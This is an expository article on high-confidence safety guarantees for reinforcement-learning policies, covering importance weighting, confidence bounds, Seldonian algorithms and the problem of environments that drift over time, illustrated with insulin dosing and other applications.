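# High-confidence safety guarantees for decision policies in changing environments

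## What the guarantee says and the ideas it rests on

A high-confidence safety guarantee is a promise that, with a probability the user picks beforehand, a new automated decision rule will do no worse than the one it replaces. The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and takes most of its tools from statistics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) set out the problem for environments that stay the same, and *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extended it to environments that change. Researchers have tried such methods on insulin dosing, sepsis treatment, online advertising and product recommendation, mostly in simulators or on old records.

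A person with type 1 diabetes might inject insulin before meals in amounts set by a doctor's rule that works tolerably well. A program analyzes months of the person's records and finds a different rule that, judging by those records, would have kept blood sugar closer to its target. Nobody has ever used the new rule, and someone now has to decide whether to switch. Rejecting a good rule would mean missing an improvement, but adopting a bad one could cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which can kill.

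### Policies, episodes and performance

A dosing rule is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. An *episode* is one complete run of decisions, here a day. Episode k is the most recent completed episode, and episode k+h is the future one of interest. Each step brings a numerical reward, such as a score for how close blood sugar is to its target, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode (later rewards are often given less weight). Because the return varies by chance, the *performance* of a policy π in episode i, written ρ(π, i), is the average return it would earn in that episode.

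The doctor's rule is the *baseline policy*, which people already accept as safe and keep if the new one fails. The proposed replacement is the *candidate policy*. The rule in use when the records were collected is the *behaviour policy*. This is often the baseline, though the records may also come from several older rules.

Most of the theory models the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities are the same in every episode. Thomas gives an example where this assumption fails: if bacteria have become resistant to a drug since the records began, an analysis of the records will overestimate how well the drug works. In a fixed environment, ρ(π, i) has the same value for every episode i. To model a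 changing environment, Chandak and colleagues give each episode its own Markov decision process, so ρ(π, i) can depend on i.

### Judging a policy that nobody has run

Importance weighting uses records collected under the behaviour policy to estimate how well the candidate policy would perform. It multiplies each recorded return by a weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking them.

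Suppose a policy chooses a low or high dose once a day. The behaviour policy picks low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2, while the candidate picks low with probability 0.4 and high with probability 0.6. A low-dose day then has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a high-dose day has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3. Suppose ten days of records contain eight low-dose days with a return of 0.5 each and two high-dose days with a return of 0.7 each. The plain average, 0.54, estimates the performance of the behaviour policy. The weighted average is (8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 3 × 0.7)/10 = 0.62, which is also what the candidate would earn on average (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7).

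The match is exact only because the ten days contain the two doses in their expected proportions. With three high-dose days the estimate would be 0.805, and with one it would be 0.435. These errors average out over many repetitions, so the estimate is unbiased, but any single estimate can be far from the true value. Estimates vary more when episodes are longer, because the weight of a day is the product of the weights of its decisions. Three high doses in a row give a weight of 27, and three low doses give a weight of 0.125.

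The method also requires the behaviour policy to have given some probability to every action the candidate might take, because the data cannot include actions that had none. Thomas shows that when this requirement is not met and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is either correct or too low on average. Underestimating a candidate's return is safe because it may make a good policy fail the test but does not help a bad one pass.

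A more serious limit is that the weights correct only for the change of policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conformal Policy Control* that past and future data differ only in how the policy distributes its actions, and add in a footnote that this assumes a stationary environment.

### Confidence bounds

With a method this noisy, the apparent improvement of 0.62 over 0.54 could easily be luck. A one-sided lower confidence bound replaces the estimate with a more cautious number computed from the data. A 95% lower bound lies at or below the true performance in at least 95 of every 100 data sets, and a 95% upper bound lies at or above it in at least as many. The lower bound is usually the sample average minus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.

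Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest methods, shows roughly how much data the guarantee needs. For n independent values between 0 and b, and a failure probability α, the margin is b√(ln(1/α)/(2n)). If daily returns lie between 0 and 1, the weighted returns in the example lie between 0 and 3. With α = 0.05 and 100 days of records, the margin is about 0.37, which puts the lower bound on the candidate at 0.25, too low to justify switching. If the estimate stayed at 0.62, the bound would exceed 0.54 only after about 2,100 days, or nearly six years. Sharper methods need less data, but under all of them the large weights increase the amount required.

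The 95% in a 95% lower bound describes how often the method would give a correct bound across all the data sets that might have been collected. Thomas warns that people commonly misread it as the probability that one particular bound is correct. For example, a researcher computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 and tells an executive that the new policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. That is wrong because nothing in the claim is random once the data are collected, and the policy's performance either reaches 0.8 or does not.

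### The guarantee and its premises

The promise that Chandak and colleagues aim for is

Pr( ρ(returned policy, k+h) ≥ ρ(baseline, k+h) ) ≥ 1 − α

The returned policy is the one the procedure outputs, either the candidate or the baseline. The failure probability α, commonly 0.05, is the largest chance the user will accept that this policy is worse than the baseline.

The procedure computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance in episode k+h and an upper bound on the baseline's, which is also unknown. Each bound fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α. The candidate replaces the baseline only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, so a candidate that passes is better whenever both bounds hold. If the candidate does not pass, the baseline stays and the two sides of the guarantee's inequality are equal.

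For that conclusion to follow, several things have to be true:

1. The records include the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action, and that policy gave some probability to every action open to the policies under comparison.
2. The episodes are independent of one another, or the method allows for their dependence.
3. A known relation connects performance in past episodes with performance in episode k+h. In a fixed environment the relation is equality.
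4. The bounds have the coverage they claim (they hold as often as they should) with the amount of data actually available.
5. The data in the test played no part in choosing the candidate.

The return must also measure what the people affected care about. The logic of the guarantee does not ensure this, so the guarantee can hold even when the return measures something else.

### Reading it word by word

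The probability is taken over the data and any random choices inside the algorithm. If 1,000 clinics each ran the procedure on their own records with α = 0.05, on average at most 50 would end up with a worse rule than they had. The chance that a deployed rule is worse can be much higher than 5%. Suppose the search for candidates is poor, and only 100 of the 1,000 clinics get a candidate that is better than their baseline. The test passes half of those, 50, and 5% of the 900 worse ones, 45. The guarantee holds, since 45 in 1,000 is under 5%, but 45 of the 95 clinics that switched now have a worse rule.

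Thomas makes the same point with an extreme case. If no policy can reach the required level, an algorithm that returns a policy at most 5% of the time still meets the definition, even though every policy it returns is bad. A patient whose clinic has just switched would want to know what share of switches go wrong, and α alone does not determine that share.

An algorithm that never changes the policy satisfies the guarantee perfectly. Chandak and colleagues point this out, adding that such an algorithm is not ideal because it brings no gain. So a low failure rate means little unless one also knows how often the procedure changed the policy and how much it gained from the changes.

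Performance is an average, so a policy can count as better even if it sometimes does very badly. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth averages 0.81, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 0.8 every day. When one policy serves many patients, the average is taken over patients as well, and small gains for most of them can outweigh serious harm to a few. The guarantee also covers only episode k+h. This limit doesn't matter in a fixed environment, but in a changing one, a policy that is better next week may be worse next month.

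Finally, the guarantee is only relative to the baseline. If the patient's response to insulin shifts so that the baseline falls from 0.54 to 0.30 and the candidate scores 0.32, the guarantee has held, but the patient is much worse off than before. An absolute guarantee would rule this out. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a fixed floor, and their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most α. If the user sets the floor at the baseline's past performance, the two guarantees are nearly equivalent in a fixed environment. They differ under drift (change over time in how the environment responds or in what it rewards), because the floor then reflects conditions that no longer exist. It may be out of reach for every policy, or so low that a harmful switch still meets it. Thomas and his colleagues caution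 that their guarantees are only approximate where the future does not resemble the past. This understates the problem, since an analysis that assumes a fixed environment sets no limit on the error.

Some versions of the relative guarantee allow the new policy to perform somewhat worse than the baseline. The problem is usually called *safe policy improvement*, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) requires that, with high probability, the new policy's performance be at least the baseline's minus a tolerance ζ. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows an error of this kind. ζ is the first thing to check when comparing two "95% safe" methods, because a large value allows the new policy to perform noticeably worse than the baseline.

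### Other promises that go by the name of safety

A user may care less about the total return than about one particular harm. An insulin rule can raise its return by cutting the hours of high blood sugar while making dangerous lows (hypoglycaemia) more frequent. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) therefore constrains the prevalence of hypoglycaemia separately from the return. It uses what it calls a Seldonian algorithm, which breaks a user's stated constraint with at most a chosen probability. In 200 trials in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, a standard learning algorithm often proposed rules that increased hypoglycaemia, even though its reward penalised hypoglycaemia. The constrained algorithm did not propose such a rule in any trial.

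That constraint is still relative, because it compares the new rule's hypoglycaemia with the old rule's. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets an absolute constraint by requiring expected cost to stay below a fixed threshold with high probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) bounds the expected harmfulness of a language model's responses, and its algorithm returns no model when the data cannot support the bound. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) require the new policy to match the baseline on every objective separately. They tried this on the dosing of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in sepsis. This looks like the better default for medicine, since it stops a gain on one measure from offsetting a loss on another, although the guarantee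 still covers only averages.

A ban on dangerous states is a stricter kind of requirement than a performance guarantee. It would require, for instance, that blood sugar never drop below some level. A policy can pass the test for a performance guarantee and still occasionally enter a dangerous state. Control engineers sometimes prove that a system will never enter certain states, but Thomas notes that they typically start from equations for how the system moves, or from an approximate model with a known limit on its error. A policy learned from one patient's records comes with neither. Thomas and colleagues hold that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur, so they settle for a high probability that it won't.

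Another family of results compares a policy with the best possible one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys algorithms that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability they return a policy within ε of optimal after a stated number of episodes. This goal is more ambitious than beating the baseline and can require far more data. Thomas (2015) estimated that one such algorithm needed about 10^17 time steps on a toy problem with a small grid, where the improvement methods in the dissertation needed about 1,000. Theorists have since tightened their bounds considerably, so the size of that gap is out of date.

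Conformal methods, which calibrate a policy on data from a safe one, keep expected loss at or below a limit *on average* over repeated calibrations. This is easy to confuse with a high-probability guarantee because the numbers look alike. Suppose the limit is a 5% rate of harm. If half of all calibrations led to policies with a 2% rate and half to policies with an 8% rate, the average would be 5% and the conformal guarantee would hold. A high-probability guarantee with α = 0.05 would fail, because half of the policies would exceed the limit, far more than the 5% allowed. If instead 95% of calibrations led to a 4% rate and the other 5% to a 60% rate, the high-probability guarantee would hold, but the average would be 6.8% and the conformal guarantee would fail. Prinster and colleagues therefore say that neither kind strictly dominates the other. They see a larger difference in what happens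 to an unsafe candidate policy. A safety test can only reject it, whereas their method caps the ratio of the candidate's action probabilities to the safe policy's, which keeps the candidate close enough to the safe policy for its expected loss to be tolerable.

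## The safety test when the environment stays the same

In a fixed environment a policy has the same performance in every episode, so the third premise of the guarantee holds automatically. The remaining task is to choose a candidate policy and bound its performance in a way that the choice doesn't invalidate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh showed how to do this in two 2015 papers. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* computes a lower bound on one policy's performance from data collected under another. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses such a bound to decide whether a candidate should replace the baseline.

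The methods in both papers protect only the return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues generalised the procedure in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) so that users can constrain whatever they regard as harmful. This is the Seldonian approach mentioned earlier, named after Hari Seldon, who predicts the future of societies statistically in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

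### From a constraint to a decision

The user begins by choosing α and a function g that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α

For a guarantee that the returned policy does no worse than the baseline, g is the baseline's performance minus the returned policy's. The user does not need to know which policies satisfy the constraint. For example, a doctor can mark days with dangerously low blood sugar in the records, and the algorithm estimates how often each policy would produce such days.

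The more common approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the return. The user has to set the size of the penalty, but the right size depends on facts about the data that the user doesn't have. In a synthetic example, Thomas and colleagues found that a penalty weight of about 4.9 held unfairness to the desired level on average. They could find that number only by generating far more data than a user would normally have.

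Next the algorithm splits the records into two parts. One version in the 2019 paper uses 20% to search for a candidate policy and 80% to test it. The search can use any method without breaking the guarantee, though a poor search produces candidates that fail the test. A good search looks for a policy that will both perform well and pass. It can predict the test result because the formula for the bound and the number of test records are known. But the prediction tends to be too optimistic, because the policy that scores best on the search data usually does so partly by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore double the margin when they predict the result.

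The algorithm then computes the bound for this candidate on the second part of the records. If the bound satisfies the constraint, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work from the University of Massachusetts, gives two reasons for allowing this answer: the user may ask for something impossible, such as two definitions of fairness that cannot hold together, or may ask for very high confidence from very little data. The design suits problems with an acceptable baseline to fall back on. Thomas and colleagues concede that it may not be viable when there is no such baseline and somebody must still decide.

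### Why the search and the test need separate data

Suppose a program tests 100 candidates on the same records with α = 0.05 and deploys any that passes. All 100 are slightly worse than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Estimates from the same records are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but Thomas and colleagues point out that the failure probability can be as large as α times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. A learning algorithm may compare thousands of policies, so the bound for the policy it selects no longer holds with 95% confidence.

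Splitting the data removes the problem because the search chooses one candidate without seeing the test records, so the candidate can be treated as if it had been fixed in advance. The guarantee's fifth premise is that the candidate is chosen independently of the test records, and trying again on the same records after a failure would violate it.

If the list of candidates is short and the user writes it down before looking at the data, the algorithm can instead test every candidate on all the records, provided it divides α among the bounds. With α = 0.05, 27 candidates and one baseline, each of the 28 bounds may fail with probability 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. In a large sample, this makes the margin of a t-test about three quarters wider, which can be better than giving up part of the data.

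### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.05, and the user knows from long experience that the baseline's average return is 0.60. The candidate averages 0.62 on test data from a trial run of the candidate itself, so the returns need no weights. Hoeffding's margin is then √(ln 20/(2n)), where n is the number of test episodes. With 1,000 episodes the margin is 0.039, so the lower bound is 0.581 and the candidate fails. With 4,000 episodes the margin is 0.019, so the lower bound is 0.601 and the candidate passes. At this average, it needs at least 3,745 episodes to pass. If the user also had to estimate the baseline's performance, the two bounds would each get half of α, and the candidate would fail even with 4,000 episodes.

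If the records come from another policy and the importance weights can reach 10, weighted returns lie between 0 and 10, and the margin becomes ten times as wide: 0.39 with 1,000 episodes and 0.19 with 4,000. Reducing it to 0.02 takes a hundred times as much data, about 374,000 episodes, or more than a thousand years at one episode a day. A weight of 10 is not extreme, since three high doses in a row had a weight of 27 in the earlier two-dose example.

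Hoeffding's inequality is this demanding because it uses only the range of the values and must hold for the worst distribution within that range. Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the spread of the data. The 2015 evaluation method builds on one of these, and Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-CoLA*, a paper on bus control, restate its formula. The method first cuts every weighted return off at a ceiling κ. From the average of the results it then subtracts

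√(2 ln(2/α) V/n) + 7κ ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the cut-off values. Cutting off large values lowers the average, which is an error in the safe direction, and it lets κ take the place of the largest possible weighted return in the second term. A separate part of the data serves to choose κ.

Student's t-test does not use the range. It divides the sample standard deviation by √n, multiplies the result by about 1.65 when α is 0.05 and the sample is large, and subtracts that from the sample average. This is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. A bootstrap bound draws many new samples from the test data with replacement, averages each one, and takes the 5th percentile of the averages. It is reliable to the extent that the test data resemble the population they were drawn from, and in large samples it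 is usually close to the t-test bound.

The table gives the number of test episodes each bound needs for a margin of 0.02, assuming standard deviations of 0.2 for plain returns and 1.2 for weighted returns.

| Bound | Uses | Plain returns (0 to 1) | Weighted returns (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | 3,745 | about 374,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, without a cut-off | range and spread | about 1,470 | about 34,600 |
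| Student's t | spread | about 270 | about 9,700 |

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its bounds rest on reasonable but false assumptions, such as exact normality. They compared Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms on synthetic data, where the task was to predict job applicants' aptitude without favouring one group. The Seldonian version, which used Hoeffding's inequality, needed about 300,000 data points to return a solution more often than not. The quasi-Seldonian version, which used a t-test, needed about 10,000. Both kept their failure rates below 5%. Thomas and colleagues also observe that scientists routinely rely on such approximations, including in high-risk medical research.

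That defence is weaker for rare harms. Suppose a policy causes a severe low on one day in 1,000. A test set of 200 days has an 82% chance of containing no such day. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the t-test puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at exactly zero. The bootstrap gives the same bound, because it resamples only harmless days. Hoeffding's upper bound is 8.7%, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Approximate bounds work best when returns vary moderately from day to day, and they are least reliable for rare disasters, which are often the reason people want a guarantee.

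### The 2019 experiments

The larger of the two data sets in the *Science* paper concerns single predictions rather than sequences of decisions, but the test works in the same way. The data set contains the scores of 43,303 students in Brazil on nine entrance exams and their grade averages, on a four-point scale, over the first three semesters of university. The task was to predict the averages from the scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The user required a gap of at most 0.05, with α = 0.05. Three variants of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 but slightly larger errors overall.

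This shows that the constraint was achievable on real data, but it is weak evidence about the failure rate. Thomas and colleagues trained each algorithm once per student, leaving that student out of the training data. The 43,303 training sets are therefore almost identical, so the result is closer to one success than to thousands of independent ones.

A second experiment on the same students is better evidence. The algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 random training sets at each of several sizes. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5% throughout. Two fairness algorithms designed by other researchers each violated at least one definition, and with small training sets they often violated even the definitions they were built to satisfy. When data were scarce, the Seldonian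 algorithms were sometimes less accurate and often refused to return a solution.

The insulin experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The dose before a meal followed a standard formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR

The two settings, CF and CR, differ from person to person. An imagined doctor proposed a range for each, and on every simulated day the baseline drew a random pair from those ranges. Some pairs were dangerous because CR values near 8.5 caused frequent hypoglycaemia. Each of the 27 candidates drew its pairs from a different region covering a quarter of the doctor's range.

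The importance weights cause no trouble in this set-up because there is only one random draw a day, so they do not multiply from meal to meal. A candidate's estimate is in effect an average over the days whose settings fell in its region. The algorithm with the safety test sometimes changed the policy after only one month of data, and after about 180 days it did so in all 200 trials. The comparison algorithm, which had no constraint, needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its proposals were safe. The first algorithm began to pass candidates frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee added little delay.

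Conditions were favourable, however, because the list of candidates was short, the patient's metabolism did not change over the months, and the doses varied at random, as they would in few real patients' records. Thomas and colleagues also used an approximate model of the patient, built from the same simulator, to reduce the noise in the estimates. Without this model, the algorithm sometimes chose a policy that increased low blood sugar, though in well under 5% of trials.

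### Restricting the policy where data are thin

A safety test accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) works one action at a time. The method counts how often the records contain each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere it may do whatever a model estimated from the data recommends. (The name has nothing to do with the bootstrap bound.)

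Suppose that in some state the baseline gives a low dose with probability 0.70, a medium dose with probability 0.28 and a high dose with probability 0.02. The records hold 350, 140 and 10 cases of these doses, and the threshold is 50 cases. The high dose falls below the threshold, so the new policy must keep its probability at 0.02, but it can divide the other 0.98 between the low and medium doses. If the medium dose looks best, the new policy gives it with probability 0.98.

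With baseline bootstrapping, one badly documented action no longer blocks improvements everywhere else. A candidate that also changed the high dose might fail a test because of those ten cases, and the patient would get no improvement. But the original method needs states that it can count, and its guarantee allows a loss relative to the baseline (the tolerance ζ described earlier). The provable tolerance shrinks only with the square root of the threshold and can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. An importance-weighted test needs no model of the environment and no countable states, so it suits problems with short episodes and complicated situations. Baseline bootstrapping is usually better when episodes are long and there are few states.

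### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Language models are convenient to test for safety because a fine-tuned model can answer held-out prompts before any user sees it. The test data are then the candidate's own responses, so they need no importance weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a second model, trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is worse, scores each response for harm, and a t-test bounds the average score. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, the procedure returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. However, all 30 candidates passed, so the test never had to reject one, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. The guarantee explicitly assumes that prompts follow the same distribution in training and deployment, and the paper lists ways this can fail, such as users rewording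 harmful requests to escape detection.

Recommender systems have to work from old records even though new items keep arriving. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) requires a new policy to reach 95% of the old one's performance and checks this with the 2015 bound. On a data set of labelled documents, two standard learning methods violated the requirement in all 30 runs under each of three baselines, earning 56% to 84% of the baseline's return. The paper's constrained method did not violate it in any run and beat the baseline by 4% to 10%. But it seldom recommended new items, because the records hold no returns for them and the bound therefore assigns them a value of zero. Kiyohara and colleagues call the method too conservative.

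The method splits the data in half but uses the second half, the test data, at every training step to adjust the strength of a penalty. The final policy therefore depends on the test data, although the paper notes that the bound requires independence. Only one number carries information from the test data into training, which may be why this dependence did no visible harm. A footnote states that the records are independent draws from a single distribution, which rules out drift.

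Kang and colleagues apply the same bound to buses that can leave their fixed route to collect passengers on request. They train a neural network to approximate the lower bound for policies close to the current one, then search for the policy with the highest predicted bound. In a simulation with nine stops, this raised the average of the worst 5% of hourly passenger counts by 11.3%, from 57.1 to 63.5. The 2015 improvement algorithm raised it by 0.8%. The comparison is not quite fair, because they use the same records to choose the policy and to compute its bound, and describe no final test on fresh records. Once the search has maximized the bound, it no longer has its stated coverage, so their policy may well be better but lacks the guarantee they claim. They state no assumption about drift.

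Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply the guarantee to the policy's training data instead of the policy itself. They start with recorded runs by simulated robots, some of which exceeded a safety budget. They rank the runs by a learned score and label 200 randomly chosen ones according to whether they went over budget. They then use an exact test to look for a cut-off score above which at most 25% of the runs are unsafe, with a failure probability of 0.1, and train the robot to imitate the runs above it. When they repeated the labelling 2,000 times for each setting, the rate of false certificates was at most 7.8%.

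This claim is about a fixed pool of past runs, so drift cannot affect it. It is also weaker, because it does not cover a policy that imitates the selected runs. On one task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

### When the answer is "no solution found"

An obvious complaint about such tests is that they mostly return nothing. The Hoeffding figures support this complaint, and Haroon and Fleming's procedure issued a certificate on only 4 of 15 tasks.

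Some of those refusals were correct. Haroon and Fleming prove that if no cut-off gives a clean enough selection, the chance of a certificate stays at or below the failure probability no matter how many labels the user collects. If the top-ranked selection is clean enough, the chance approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. They also give a formula for this chance, which a user can estimate from existing labels to judge whether collecting more would help. Other refusals rejected acceptable policies, since the policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks but received no certificate on most of those 12.

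Rare certificates are also less trustworthy, for the same reason that rare switches were in the earlier clinic example. On one task, fewer than 1% of the repeated labellings produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

The amount of data needed to test a policy depends largely on the size of the improvement, and grows with the inverse square of the gain. With plain returns and Hoeffding's inequality, a gain of 0.05 over a known baseline takes about 600 episodes, 0.02 takes 3,745, and 0.01 takes about 15,000. Approximate bounds reduce all of these numbers but follow nearly the same rule. The complaint that these tests need too much data is therefore right for small refinements. It is also right for long episodes and for candidates far from the behaviour policy, because the importance weights become large. It is much less persuasive for a substantial improvement on a poor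 baseline, or when the candidate can safely produce its own test data.

Collecting more data, the usual remedy, makes the assumption of a fixed environment harder to believe. At one episode a day, 3,745 episodes take more than ten years, and few patients respond to insulin the same way for that long. The 270 episodes needed for the t-test still take nine months.

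## What drift is and why some assumption about it is needed

Chandak and colleagues model each episode as its own Markov decision process, which stays fixed during the episode. In their model, drift is any difference between these processes in the rewards or in how likely each next state is after an action. The states, available actions and starting-state probabilities are the same in every episode.

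### Kinds of drift

Drift can be smooth or abrupt. A patient's insulin sensitivity may fall a little each week, whereas a robot fitted with new sensors faces a different problem from one day to the next. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definitions. Under smooth drift, the environment differs between two dates by at most a constant times the time between them. Under abrupt drift, it stays fixed for a while and then switches to another. These labels are not used consistently, so a method's assumptions are a safer guide than its label. For example, *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) classes an earlier forecasting method by Chandak's group as one for abrupt drift, but the safety test built on that method assumes that performance does not jump.

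Drift also differs in its cause. Outside factors cause passive drift, the policy's own past actions cause active drift, and hybrid drift has both causes. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, simulated all three:

- **Passive:** a diabetes patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption swing between two settings, whatever doses the policy gives.
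- **Active:** a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, and after each episode the engine loses force in proportion to how fast the car drove.
- **Hybrid:** a dispatcher sends air ambulances to casualties in a conflict zone. Outside events change the rate of urgent calls, and each ambulance gets slower the more often the dispatcher uses it.

The cause of drift matters because records of active drift show the changes that the behaviour policy caused, and the candidate policy might cause different ones. For example, a robot that walks wears out its motors more slowly than one that runs. Khetarpal and colleagues think hybrid drift is the most typical of real applications, although most experiments in the field assume passive drift.

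A third distinction is between a change in who is served and a change in how people respond. HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, has had both. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the app's first trial enrolled healthy but sedentary adults, and its second enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure (stage 1 hypertension). The designers could use the first trial's data but could not assume it represented the new group. The app also has to limit its suggestions, because people who receive too many get used to them and stop paying attention. This change in response is active drift, because the app causes it.

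Suppose a policy scores 0.7 with healthy adults and 0.4 with hypertensive ones. If 80% of users are healthy, its performance is 0.64. If the share falls to 50%, its performance is 0.55, even though nobody responds differently. An analyst who knows the new shares and has old records from both groups can calculate the 0.55. A change in how people respond is harder to handle, because the old records contain no examples of the new response. The 2020 definition does not directly cover a change in who arrives, because it fixes the starting-state probabilities, which the 2023 definition allows to vary.

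### Why no guarantee is possible without an assumption

Suppose a safety test had to work for every possible sequence of environments. Two sequences could be the same in episodes 1 to k, so that the records look the same, but differ in episode k+h. In that episode, the actions that the candidate favours earn high rewards in the first sequence, while the actions that the baseline favours earn them in the second, where the candidate is worse than the baseline.

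The procedure uses only the records, so it deploys the candidate with the same probability in both futures. This probability can be at most α, because every deployment in the second future is a failure. The same limit therefore applies in the first future, however much better the candidate is. With α = 0.05, a user could do equally well by ignoring the records and switching at random one time in twenty.

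Chandak and colleagues argue that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance could lie anywhere between the best and worst possible outcomes, regardless of the data. In their 2023 paper, they add that passive drift alone is enough to cause this. Collecting data from more episodes helps against noise but does not narrow this range.

One reviewer of the 2020 paper by Chandak and colleagues asked whether adding a state to the model would solve the problem. In a sense it always can, because Khetarpal and colleagues show that any drifting environment is equivalent to a fixed one whose state includes the time, which the policy does not observe. But time never repeats, so the records contain no data from the future state "day k+h".

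An added variable helps only if its values recur. Shimizu and colleagues give the example of music listeners whose tastes differ between weekdays and weekends. Past Saturdays are then evidence about next Saturday, if next Saturday resembles them in relevant ways. That resemblance is again an assumption about the future, though often a believable one.

### Limiting how much the environment changes

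An obvious repair is to assume that the environment changes only a little from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues prove that under such a limit the performance of any policy changes by at most L per episode, and so by at most L × h over h episodes, where

L = γRmax·εP/(1−γ)² + εR/(1−γ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.
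- Rmax is the largest size of a single reward, so rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax.
- εP limits the change in the next-state probabilities. For any state and action, add up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next states, ignoring their signs. The total is at most εP.
- εR is the most that the average reward for any state and action can change.

Suppose γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1, and εP = εR = 0.001. About 100 steps matter, so returns lie between −100 and 100. The reward term is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and the transition term is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9, so L = 10. The transition term is much larger because a different next state can affect every later reward, and such a change can occur at any of the 100 or so steps. After twenty episodes the bound allows a change of 200, which is the whole range, so it doesn't rule out a policy falling from the highest possible return to the lowest in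 that time.

Chandak and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that the change can be as large as the bound allows. But their example has γ = 0, which removes the transition term, so it shows only that the reward term is exact. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the smallest bound that holds for two environments differing by given amounts. They point out that the older formula in effect lets more than 100% of the probability move elsewhere, which exaggerates the error when γ is close to 1. With the same numbers (and rewards rescaled to fit their formula), the largest possible change is about 9.5 after one episode and about 100 after twenty.

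So the return cannot swing across its whole range in twenty episodes, but it can swing across half of it. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and loses 1 per step forever after it breaks. At first it never breaks, and its return is 100. Each episode then adds 0.0005 to the probability that it breaks at any given step, the most that εP = 0.001 allows. After twenty episodes that probability is 1%, and the average return has fallen to about zero.

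This gives a safety test very little usable information. A t-test on 270 daily episodes, as in the earlier example, would use records averaging about 135 days old. Over 135 episodes, even the sharper formula allows a change of about 176 out of 200. Using only the last few days would reduce this error but leave too few returns to average. To keep the possible change over 270 episodes within 1% of the range, both limits would have to be below one in a million. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the limits help only when they are so small that the environment is effectively fixed.

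The result depends heavily on γ. With the same limits, the older bound covers the whole range of returns after 200 episodes if γ = 0.9, and after two if γ = 0.999. Medical problems tend to need a high γ, which makes the bound worse. In the insulin simulator, the policy makes a decision every minute, so with γ = 0.99 a reward five hours away has only 5% of its full weight. Accounting for a dose's later effects requires a γ closer to 1.

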